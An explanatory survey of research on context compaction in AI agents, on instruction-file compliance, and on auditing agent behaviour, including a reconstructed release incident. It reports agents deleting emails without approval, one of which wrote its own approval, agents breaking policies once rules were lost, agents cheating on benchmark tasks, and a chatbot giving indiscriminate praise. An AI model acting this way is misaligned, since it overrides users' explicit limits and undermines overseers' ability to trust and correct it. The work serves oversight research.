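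Salle and colleagues used a fairly typical compaction prompt. The summary should cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, which technical decisions matter, and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". The harness then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The old conversation may still exist on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

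*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harnesses Codex and Gemini CLI compact context by summarizing it and do nothing else. OpenCode can also clear the results of old tool calls, and Claude Code tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, before summarizing.

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), open models compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens into summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Their summaries of conversations a tenth as long were about the same size.

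The next compaction summarizes the earlier summary plus whatever followed it. Going back to the full transcript each time would be expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a single request to condense 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

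Suppose that on Monday a developer types "never publish on a Friday" and keeps the same session open all week. If the harness compacts the conversation three times before Friday, the rule will still be in the model's context only if all three summaries repeat it. If each summary independently has an 80% chance of repeating it, the chance that the rule remains is 0.8³, or about 51%.

### How much a summary has to hold

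Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game. An opponent picks a collection of items X, such as facts, decisions and instructions. A condenser turns them into a message no longer than a budget B. Only then does a query q arrive, and an interpreter has to answer it from the message alone:

answer = Int(Cond(X), q), where the length of Cond(X) is at most B

In an agent, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is any later call that reads it. The condenser selects what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need.

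The main result equates this game with an older problem in mathematics, in which Alice knows X, Bob knows q, and Alice may send Bob one message. The smallest budget that keeps an agent's error below a given level equals the length of the shortest message that lets Bob do equally well. Known lower limits on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to every summary, whichever model writes or reads it.

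Some of these limits are severe. Suppose an agent has listed the N outside packages that a project uses, and someone later asks whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. If there are U possible packages, the agent needs a summary of at least about N × log₂(U/N) bits to answer correctly for every such list. When U is much larger than N, such a summary is no better than keeping the original list.

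Standing rules are much easier to preserve. "Never publish on a Friday" takes fewer than ten tokens, so even a 400-token summary has room for it. When such a rule disappears, it is usually because the summarizer used the space for something else.

In practice, a model's summary can hold less than the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the compacted context were little better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

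The analysis covers a single compaction, which is the best case because a second can only discard more. How quickly errors build up over a session is still an open problem.

### An inbox cleared without approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Wang and colleagues write that the deletions reportedly began after the size of the inbox triggered compaction. One user's report can't establish the cause, so they tried to reproduce the failure.

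In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to go through a mailbox of 460 emails and suggest what to delete. It was also told "don't act until I tell you to", but it had a delete tool it could use without an approval check. The emails totaled about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context at 100,000. Afterwards, a scripted user told the agent to keep going, in one of five wordings, but never approved a deletion.

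| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unapproved deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The instruction remained in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lacked the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was still there (8%).

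The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued once with each of the five wordings, so the instruction survived in just five separate summaries. The first two columns also don't isolate the effect of compaction, because the later sessions were further into the task. The last two columns are a cleaner comparison because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. There, repeating the instruction cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half.

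Repeating the rule didn't bring the number back to zero. In one session, the agent wrote the approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. The summary may have changed the task as well as dropped the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a request for suggestions had become an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

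### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 standing rules into a range of long conversations and checked whether the compacted versions still contained them. On average, 17% of the rules survived. Rules about how to reach an answer, such as a requirement to verify something first, survived least often. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

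Rules stated once, without emphasis, at the start of a long session were the most likely to be lost. When gpt-oss-120b summarized agent sessions with the better of two prompts, it kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Marking a first-message rule as important raised survival from 24% to 38%. Rules also survived more often in shorter conversations, with rates near 90% at 10,000 tokens in the best cases.

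The 17% average probably understates how many rules survive in ordinary coding work, because most of the test conversations were artificial. Each chat transcript, for example, joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as obsolete. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues.

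A lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. For the GitHub constraints, Wang and colleagues offered a model two actions, one of which broke the rule. The model chose the permitted action in 80% to 86% of cases when working from the compacted context, compared with 93% to 98% when they added the rule back. Presumably, the model would do what many of these rules require even without them. An auditor who finds a rule missing from a summary still has to check whether the agent went on to break it.

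### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often a missing rule leads to a forbidden action. Each session in Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, begins with a policy, for example that the agent must never email anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something the policy forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The effect of compaction is a difference between two violation rates:

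decay = v(compacted history, request) − v(full history, request)

Here v is the share of runs in which the agent takes the forbidden action.

Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models. With the full history in context, no agent broke the policy in any of the 189 runs. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%.

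The kind of rule made a large difference. For five ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, violations rose by 50 percentage points. For four widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6. Models learn these norms in training and tend to refuse to break them even without a written rule. A team's rule against publishing on Fridays is much closer to the company policies, because a model wouldn't have learned it in training.

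To find out whether the summary or the agent was responsible, Chen had three models write summaries and then ran all three as agents on each summary. The table shows how often the agents broke five company policies, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
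| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

With GLM's summaries, every agent did fairly well. When GLM worked from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the policy in 53% of runs, so its good record came mostly from its summaries. The agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was the agent, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. A team that hands summarizing to a cheaper model should still treat this as a policy change, and an auditor should record which model wrote each summary.

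A further test with GLM supports the explanation that the missing text causes the violations. GLM never broke the policy when it received a long, uncompacted history. It broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary left the policy out, and in no runs when the policy was restored to the same summary.

The 30% figure depends on how short the harness makes its summaries, and Chen deliberately set small word limits. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the policy in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, only 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Harnesses that allow longer summaries should lose fewer rules per compaction, but the losses accumulate. In another of Chen's tests, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

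Chen also delivered the same policies by different routes. Compaction caused no additional violations when the policy was in the system message, because the harness left that message out of the compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it was text returned by a tool. A harness can protect other text in the same way, so an auditor needs to know what the harness does with each source of instructions when it compacts. The auditor can't infer this from the message's label. Claude Code, for instance, delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message but reloads some of these files after compaction.

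### Task scores stay level while rules disappear

Chen's sessions are short and were built for the experiment. Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks, in which agents spend hours reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs or training small models. They ran all the tasks in OpenCode and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, OpenAI's two models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run.

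Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on the paper-reproduction tasks when compaction was frequent. It scored 0.38 at the lowest compaction threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Each task was run only twice per setting, so small effects could easily have been missed.

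None of the four alternatives beat the ordinary summary. The agent's reasoning and the choice of summarizer mattered for some models. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the paper tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 was not measurably affected.

The summaries preserved rules much less well than scores. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules, stated only once, in the first message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarization prompt included an explicit request for constraints.

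| Model | Average number of the three rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A model judged whether each rule was present, and its labels mostly matched those of a person who independently labelled 110 of the summaries. The rising average may overstate how quickly any one model loses rules. Claude compacted only about five times per run at the lowest threshold, so the late summaries probably come mainly from the OpenAI models, which lost more rules from the start.

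Salle and colleagues caution against concluding that the agents cheated because they had lost the rules against cheating. Some agents downloaded or copied the original program, but they began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. Cheating might even contribute to the loss of the rules, if a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to repeat it in its summary.

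They also looked at how people's own instructions fare, using 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another model call checked the summary that followed. Overall, 81% of the constraints survived, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Example from a release session (invented) | Missing from the next summary |
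|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "The release notes need a section on security fixes" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Show me the notes before you continue" | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | "Don't touch the billing package" | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues think models keep what they need to continue the task, which often doesn't include rules about how to work. Files on disk add to this difference because they help the agent recover its progress more than its rules. If the notes already have a security section, the agent can see it, but no file shows that it was supposed to leave the billing package alone. Benchmarks mostly measure the finished work, so a score can stay level even when the agent has lost the rules about how to do that work.

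The 81% here is much higher than the 17% found by Wang and colleagues, but the real sessions were coherent, the summarizers were different models, and many of the constraints described the product itself. Even so, instructions about how to work were especially easy to lose in both studies. The exact percentages are less certain, since the overall loss in the real sessions was 24.5% instead of 19% when a model from another family judged it. The study of real sessions also didn't measure whether agents then went against the missing instructions.

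### Ways to keep a rule in the context

Asking for a better summary helps, but not enough. Wang and colleagues wrote a summarization prompt specifically to preserve standing rules, and its best survival rate on the chat transcripts was 37.6%. The more effective remedies keep the rules out of the summary altogether.

In Chen's version, called pinning, the harness stores the rules separately and reinserts them word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make agents overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation.

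With pinning, a reviewer can read the harness code to confirm that every new context includes the stored rules. Someone still has to decide which sentences to store, and a rule that nobody has stated in a quotable form can't be pinned. Pinning also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the rules, and Chen found that planted text could sometimes defeat both summaries and pinned rules.

Wang and colleagues automated the choice of which rules to keep from a conversation. A small model reads each user message, picks out instructions meant to last, and adds them to a list that the harness attaches to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the rules survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model also records the words in the user's message that support each rule, so an auditor can check the list against those words without reading the rest of the conversation.

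The extractor did worst on rules about actions, keeping 88% of them. These include the rules whose loss does the most harm, such as an instruction not to send or delete anything. As described, the procedure also only adds rules to the list. If a user writes "don't act until I tell you to" and later "go ahead", the old rule could stay on the list, and the agent would have to work out that the later message had lifted it.

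A third approach is to keep rules in files and reload them after compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at the start of the session, including the project's root CLAUDE.md and the user's personal one. It also rereads up to five files the agent has worked with, choosing the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens.

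A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory doesn't return automatically after compaction. It entered the conversation when the agent accessed a file there, so the summary replaces it along with the rest of the conversation. The same applies to rules limited to certain paths. If a rule has to last, Anthropic advises moving it to the root CLAUDE.md or removing the path restriction.

In the running example, suppose the team now uses CLAUDE.md throughout. After a compaction, its instructions would be in the following state:

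| Instruction | Where it is | What the model has after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask before publishing | Root CLAUDE.md | The full text, loaded again |
| Run the accounting tests | `packages/billing/CLAUDE.md` | Whatever the summary kept, presumably until the agent next opens a file there |
| Never publish on a Friday | Typed by the developer | Whatever the summary kept |
| Release steps | A skill the agent has already used | The start of the text, up to a size limit |
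| Release steps | A skill the agent hasn't used | Nothing, not even the skill's name in the list of available skills |

The last row follows from Anthropic's description of a session, in which the list of skills is the only startup content that Claude Code doesn't reinsert after compaction. If a team keeps its release procedure in a skill and the first request for a release comes after a compaction, the agent may not know that the procedure exists unless someone invokes the skill by name.

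Reloading lets an auditor trace the text to a file with a history in version control, but it preserves only what somebody has written in the right file. The developer who typed the Friday rule could make it last by adding it to the root CLAUDE.md, but it would then apply to every later session in the project. If somebody edits the file during a session, the reloaded text may differ from the original, so a log needs to include both versions.

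Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full conversation to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and it lowered those of GPT-5.3-Codex on the paper tasks. An auditor could still compare the saved conversation with the summary to see exactly which rules had been lost.

### Summaries that nobody can read

Such a comparison requires a summary in readable text. Claude Code produces one, so Salle and colleagues could check its summaries for the users' constraints. The version of Codex that Tirmazi and colleagues examined also replaced the history with a summary, which the model wrote in response to a fixed prompt.

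With the compaction service in OpenAI's programming interface, a developer sets a token threshold or requests compaction directly, and the service returns an encrypted item to include in the next call. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer can store it and send it back, but can't read it to check whether a rule such as "never publish on a Friday" is still there. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes an equivalent service for its Grok models that also returns an encrypted item.

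Part of the new context may still be readable. In OpenAI's example of a response, the user's message appears in plain text, followed by the encrypted item. A post on the company's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which said that compaction would keep all the user's messages word for word and encrypt only the rest. Under that version, the Friday rule that the user typed would have survived every compaction, while an instruction file that the agent had read with a tool would have been hidden in the encrypted item. The current guide states only that the new context "can also include retained items".

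The guide is much more exact about settings than about rules written in prose. During automatic compaction, the service preserves tools that the developer added mid-conversation and repeats the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format in a separate, readable item. For rules in prose, the guide says only that the encrypted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning".

The developer's program can store everything it sends and receives, so an auditor of a system built on this service can still keep a full record of the conversation up to each compaction. After that the record is incomplete, because the auditor can't read the encrypted item. Asking the model which rules apply would give some indication, but its answer could omit a rule that still influences the agent or include one the agent will ignore. A developer can avoid part of the problem by resending the standing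 rules in plain text after every compaction. The log then shows that the Friday rule was in the context when somebody asked for version 2.4, whatever the encrypted item contains.

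## Audits of real work, developers' questions and incidents

Someone auditing finished work usually has much less evidence than an experimenter, who chooses the rules, records the whole context and can repeat the run. Often the auditor has only a repository with an instruction file and the commits an agent made. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues used this kind of evidence in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*. They matched each of 621 versions of instruction files from public projects with the commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while that version was current. They kept only commits with a strong sign of an agent's authorship, such as a bot account or a line crediting the tool, which left 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.

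### Which instructions leave a trace

A language model picked out 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Most of them dropped out before anyone could compare them with a commit:

| Stage | Instructions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| The file states the instruction explicitly | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| It also describes something an agent can do | 8,726 | 58.6% |
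| Changed files would also show whether the agent did it | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| A model wrote an acceptable script to check it | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| At least one commit gave the script something to check | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The 6,552 figure is probably too high, because the model labeled too many instructions as checkable. In a sample that a person reviewed, only about 28% of the genuine instructions met the first three conditions.

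Even a perfectly clear instruction can be impossible to check from a commit, because a commit records changes to files and not the commands an agent ran. Voria and colleagues give the example "Run the linter." A linter that finds no faults changes nothing, so clean code could mean that the agent ran the linter or that it wrote clean code without running it. Faulty code doesn't show that the agent skipped the linter, since it may have run it and ignored the report. This problem most affected instructions for building and running software, which made up 8.8% of the explicit, actionable instructions but only 2.9% of those that changed files could confirm.

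Such an audit could check only part of the release paragraph. A commit would show whether the agent updated the version number and wrote a summary for users, but not whether it ran `npm test`, stopped after a failure or asked before publishing. The team presumably cares most about these last three, and only a log of the session would show them.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten scripts to check it and ten pairs of invented commits to test the scripts. In each pair, one commit followed the instruction and the other broke it. Voria and colleagues ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its correct answers overlapped enough with another script's.

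A script that checks Python function names has nothing to assess in a commit that only edits a settings file, but 62.3% of the accepted scripts would report compliance in cases like this. The study therefore ran each script only on commits that touched the same type of file as its invented examples. There were no such commits for half of the scripts, and the rest produced 18,594 checks.

### Always or never

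Agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits on average. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time.

Thin evidence accounts for some of this. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had exactly one, where the rate can only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. Suppose agents followed every instruction in 60% of commits, independently each time. The chance of finding five successes or five failures in five commits would then be:

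0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09

So luck can't explain the split, but faulty scripts might explain part of it. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If the instruction is to name each test after its module, "for example `billing.test.ts`", a faulty script might accept only a file with exactly that name. Nearly every commit would then fail, and the instruction would count as one that agents never follow. A script that is too lenient would instead pass every commit. Because both faults repeat from one commit to the next, they push measured compliance towards 0% or 100%.

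Voria and colleagues compare instruction files to a switch that is either on or off. They conclude that spot checks give little assurance, since seeing five instructions obeyed is weak evidence that a sixth will be. Their figures fit this, but the study can't separate the consistency of the agents from that of the scripts that check them. They also describe the reported rate of non-compliance as a minimum, because lenient scripts miss violations. But overly strict scripts count compliant behavior as violations, as Voria and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, so the true rate could be higher or lower than reported.

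Two other problems affect the "never" group. The scripts checked whole files instead of only the lines an agent had changed, so an old violation could count against the agent each time it edited that file. The researchers also knew which instruction file was in the repository but not what the harness had loaded, so agents may not have received some of the instructions they were recorded as never following.

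The study also has no commits made without the instructions, so it can't say how much of the compliance the text caused.

Two differences remained when Voria and colleagues required more commits per instruction. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% vs. 49.2%), and Copilot followed instructions more often than Claude Code (66.0% vs. 52.2%). The second comparison doesn't account for differences between the instructions in the two agents' files. The study provides almost no evidence about security because only 18 security instructions reached the final stage.

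### Pull requests before and after the file

Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, looked at acceptance instead of compliance. They compared how often projects merged agents' pull requests before and after adding an instruction file, using 15,549 pull requests from 148 projects. For each project they calculated the relative change:

change = (merge rate after − merge rate before) ÷ merge rate before

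The merge rate rose by at least 20% in 27.7% of projects and fell by at least 20% in 26.35%. When smaller changes are included, it fell in 76 projects, rose in 65 and stayed the same in seven.

These results are roughly what we would expect if the files had no general effect, but they don't establish that. A project needed only five pull requests before adding the file and five after to be included, so going from three merges to four counts as a 33% increase. The study also had no comparison group of projects without instruction files, and models and tasks may have changed over the same months.

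The median instruction file was 976 words long in projects whose merge rate rose by at least 20%, and 569 words in projects whose merge rate fell by at least 20%. Arabat and Sayagh take this as a reason to study what makes a file good. The difference is weak evidence that writing more helps, because the statistical effect was small and a team that writes a detailed file may also choose the agent's tasks more carefully. Dos Santos and colleagues also found most of the contradictions in longer files.

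Effort didn't clearly rise or fall either. Among the 99 projects with enough merged pull requests to compare, discussion increased significantly in 15 and decreased in eight, while merging took longer in 13 and less time in eight. In one project, Boxtribute, the median time to merge fell from about 72 hours to 22 after developers worked out detailed guidance with Copilot, but given the mixed results across projects, that case alone isn't enough to credit the file.

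### A chatbot compared with its system prompt

An auditor needs transcripts to see how a system talks to people, because commits don show this. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, had a complete set from a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered nearly identical questions in a written survey. The trial ran twice, with a different system prompt each time.

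The audit covered 17,930 conversation turns with 185 people. Two researchers independently labelled a sample for behaviours such as praise, advice and challenge (raising a doubt that the participant hadn't raised). Language models labelled the rest, after the team tested them against the researchers' labels for each behaviour.

| What the prompt required | Which prompt | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
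| End each activity with the scripted steps | Both | Did so in 97% and 98% of sessions |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies complied |
| Ask one question at a time | First | 39% of turns demanded two or more answers |
| Get at least 15 responses per session | First | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Don't automatically validate everything | Second | Praised or reassured in 51.7% of turns |
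| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged in 1.2% of turns |

Nepal and colleagues point out that anyone could check every rule the chatbot followed from its output. But the chatbot mostly broke the rules about single questions and 15 responses, which were just as easy to check. Writing a rule in countable terms therefore doesn't ensure that a model follows it, but it does make failures easier to find. A short program can count responses, whereas finding that the chatbot almost never challenged anyone took a codebook, two human coders and tests of several models.

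In a rough comparison of the two prompts, the first didn't mention challenge and the second asked for it, yet the rates of challenge were 1.1% and 1.2%. The human coders agreed rather poorly on what counted as a challenge, but the behaviour is so rare that this hardly affects the conclusion. Praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% under the second prompt, whose rule on praise was more firmly worded. That rule may have had some influence even though the chatbot didn't comply with it, but the participants were different too, so the wording may not be the reason for the drop.

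The chatbot's praise also seems to have depended little on what people said. It praised about half of the turns in which participants explored options, described a bad day or typed a few words, and 67% of those in which they committed to something. A designer who read a few friendly replies would probably miss this pattern, which is visible only when someone counts how often the chatbot gives praise.

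In the larger of the two studies, people who used the chatbot ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who wrote on their own. This was associated with how often the chatbot asked someone to settle on a goal or a step, but not with the praise. Participants who were asked more often reported more doubt at the end, even after adjustment for their initial doubt. When people avoided choosing, the chatbot nearly always asked again, and the commitments they then made were the most weakly worded in the data.

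This association may not be causal. Hesitant people attract more repeated questions and may also be the ones who end up doubtful. It was also the only one of 32 such associations to survive a correction for multiple testing, and the smaller study didn't reproduce it convincingly. But the demands to decide came from the prompt, which instructed the chatbot to get a decision out of each activity. An auditor who only compared conduct with instructions would have marked this behaviour as correct. Auditors sometimes have to measure what happened to a system's users to find out whether it did what its designers intended.

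GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond better to instructions about manner. Anyone who wanted to apply the figures to a current chatbot would first need to measure them again with the same codebook.

### What people ask when they change a prompt

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, studied the questions developers have while editing prompts, before any audit. An embedded prompt is one that a program fills in and sends to a model, such as a travel company's instructions to its booking chatbot with the customer's details added. The researchers interviewed 16 developers to draw up a list of things developers need to know, then refined it by watching eight others change prompts. They surveyed 50 developers to find out which needs mattered most, and compared the final list of 50 needs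 with the features of 72 research and commercial tools.

Sixteen of the 50 needs had no tool that met them, including four of the most important. Even where a suitable tool existed, most developers found the information by hand. Liang and colleagues expect that some needs will never go away completely, because a model's workings are opaque and the same input can produce different outputs.

Their vocabulary helps explain why an old prompt is hard to investigate. They distinguish a prompt's content, a version of it, a single run, the settings of that run, and the prompt's behaviour, meaning a description of the outputs it tends to produce. Version control stores the content and the versions. A prompt playground, a popular kind of tool for trying out wording, displays a run's output but doesn't systematically keep descriptions of behaviour. A team can therefore recover the exact wording it used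 in March but have no record of how the model behaved with it.

Instruction files are probably even harder than embedded prompts. The developer of an embedded prompt controls the program around it and knows roughly what input to expect, but the author of an AGENTS.md file may not know which agent will read it.

Reviewers' comments show what people ask about instruction files in particular. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* sorts the comments on proposed changes into 16 kinds of concern. These are some of them, with the number of comments that raised each one:

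| Question | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is something missing? | 775 | The file doesn't say what a test needs before it can run |
| Does this conflict with another rule or file? | 359 | The required Node.js version differs from the one in the project's settings |
| Will this command or link work? | 311 | A link has the wrong capitalization |
| Is this true of the project? | 262 | A build command runs more than the file claims |
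| Will the agent load this when it should? | 140 | A rule should load on demand instead of every time |
| Should this rule exist at all? | 109 | The team may not want agents to use a certain feature |
| Is this out of date? | 78 | A tool change has already fixed the problem |
| Should code do this instead? | 23 | A linter already enforces the rule |

These are sensible questions, and a knowledgeable colleague can answer most of them by reading. None of the 16 categories covers requests to test the new wording on an agent.

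Reviewers are less likely to read these edits carefully because of how they are submitted. In 69% of the pull requests, the instruction file was part of a larger change, usually one that included code. In about a third of them, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instructions. Two-thirds only added text, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare it with.

People and AI reviewers also noticed different things. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of people's comments but only 5.4% of those from AI reviewers, which focused far more on formatting. The three agents that found so few of the human reviewers' concerns in a separate test sometimes did worse than miss a problem. OpenCode, for example, praised one file for avoiding a "legacy" folder, when a person had objected that no such folder existed.

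When a coding agent reviews a proposed version of an instruction file that its harness has loaded, it may be following the instructions it is supposed to judge. A team could remove this source of bias by running the agent outside the project and giving it the new file as an ordinary document, but the agent would still lack the project knowledge that people's comments drew on.

### Three changes to Claude Code

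In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for about six weeks that the product had become worse. Anthropic published an explanation in April. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three separate changes to the product around the model, one to a default setting, one to code and one to the system prompt. The model weights and the programming interface through which other companies use the models hadn't changed.

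| Began | Change | What went wrong | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce waiting | Anthropic later considered the trade-off a mistake | By 20 April |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | Added a system prompt instruction to be less wordy | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

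The third change is the most instructive for prompt reviewers because its wording gave no obvious reason to expect worse code. LeadDev reports that the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, which a reviewer would expect to shorten its messages. The model may use the text between tool calls to work out what to do next, in which case limiting the words also limits its planning, but this explanation is easier to think of once the problem is known.

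Anthropic also says that the line caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes". A reviewer who considered the edit alone, or tested it with an older version of the rest of the prompt, could reasonably have approved it. A reviewer can't trace which other lines of a system prompt an edit might affect, as they could in the ten-line release program.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but took a while to find the causes. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The investigation began more than a month before the prompt edit, so we can't tell from this account what tests the edit itself went through.

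The fault in the code lasted 15 days, compared with four for the prompt instruction, so the episode doesn't simply favour code over text. Willison (2026) singled out the code fault in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Once engineers know where to look, though, the code fault is easier to confirm. An engineer can read the code, see that it clears the reasoning at every turn, and check this with a single test. Showing that a request for brevity makes code worse requires running many tasks with and without it and comparing the averages.

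A team that kept the same CLAUDE.md and used the same model throughout would have found no sign of any of the three changes in its version control. A complete log of requests and settings could have revealed the lower reasoning effort, the missing reasoning and the new line in the prompt, but it wouldn't have shown which of them caused a particular piece of bad code.

### Reconstructing a release

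Suppose the small team finds on a Friday afternoon that its agent has published version 2.4, and nobody remembers approving it. The session began on Monday. The root CLAUDE.md contains an instruction to ask before publishing, and somebody had typed "never publish on a Friday".

If the harness logged its tool calls, the team can establish the sequence of events as certainly as for any program. Without the log, the team would have only the repository and the published package, roughly what Voria and colleagues had, and couldn't tell whether the tests had run.

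The history of CLAUDE.md would show who wrote the line about asking, and perhaps why, but only the saved requests would show which instructions the agent had when it published. In the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries often dropped instructions about process. If a summary dropped the Friday rule, the requests would show at which compaction it disappeared.

The log might also contain the message "get 2.4 out today", which somebody typed an hour before. To decide whether that was approval, the team could borrow a precaution from the audit of the career chatbot and have two people read the exchange separately, writing down their verdicts before they talk. If they disagree, the instruction was ambiguous, which is more useful to know than who was at fault.

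The hardest thing to find out is why the agent published. The team could restore the saved context from just before the publish command, connect the agent to a fake package registry so nothing goes public, and rerun it from that point many times. Suppose it publishes without asking in 12 of 40 runs, but in only 2 of 40 when the team removes the message about getting 2.4 out today. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the message evidently makes the agent more likely to publish without asking. The message still may not have caused Friday's release, because the agent sometimes does this without it.

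Replays also need the same model, and if the provider has since withdrawn or altered it, the team would be testing a different system. Similarly, the inbox deletions that Wang and colleagues re-created show only that a lost instruction can lead to such a failure. The number of replays also grows quickly with each changed line. If the team has changed three lines of its instructions since the last normal release, and the lines might interact as Anthropic's did, it has eight combinations to try, or 320 runs at 40 each.

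With the ten-line program, the team could skip the replays and would only have to find out who typed "yes", or who published the package without using the program.

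## Moving behaviour between text and code

The team whose agent published on a Friday could make the next investigation easier by moving part of its release procedure back into code. Several research groups have built systems that do this automatically, and one has instead rewritten coded harnesses as text. All of them had to decide which parts of a procedure a model can interpret and which need exact execution.

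### From code to text

Pan and colleagues, whose harness documents were far shorter than the code they replaced, divide their system into four layers:

1. The base agent is a small program that calls a model in a loop and gives it one tool, a terminal. Through the terminal, the agent can run programs and start further copies of itself.
2. The runtime policy is a fixed text that tells the base agent how to carry out any harness document.
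3. The harness document sets out the procedure for one particular harness.
4. Scripts and adapters are ordinary code for operations that have to be exact, such as running tests and parsing the results.

The top-level agent reads the two texts and coordinates the work by starting a child agent for each task and giving it a description of that task. For a release, the document would put the tests before the version update, and a script would run `npm test`, but a model would decide when to call the script.

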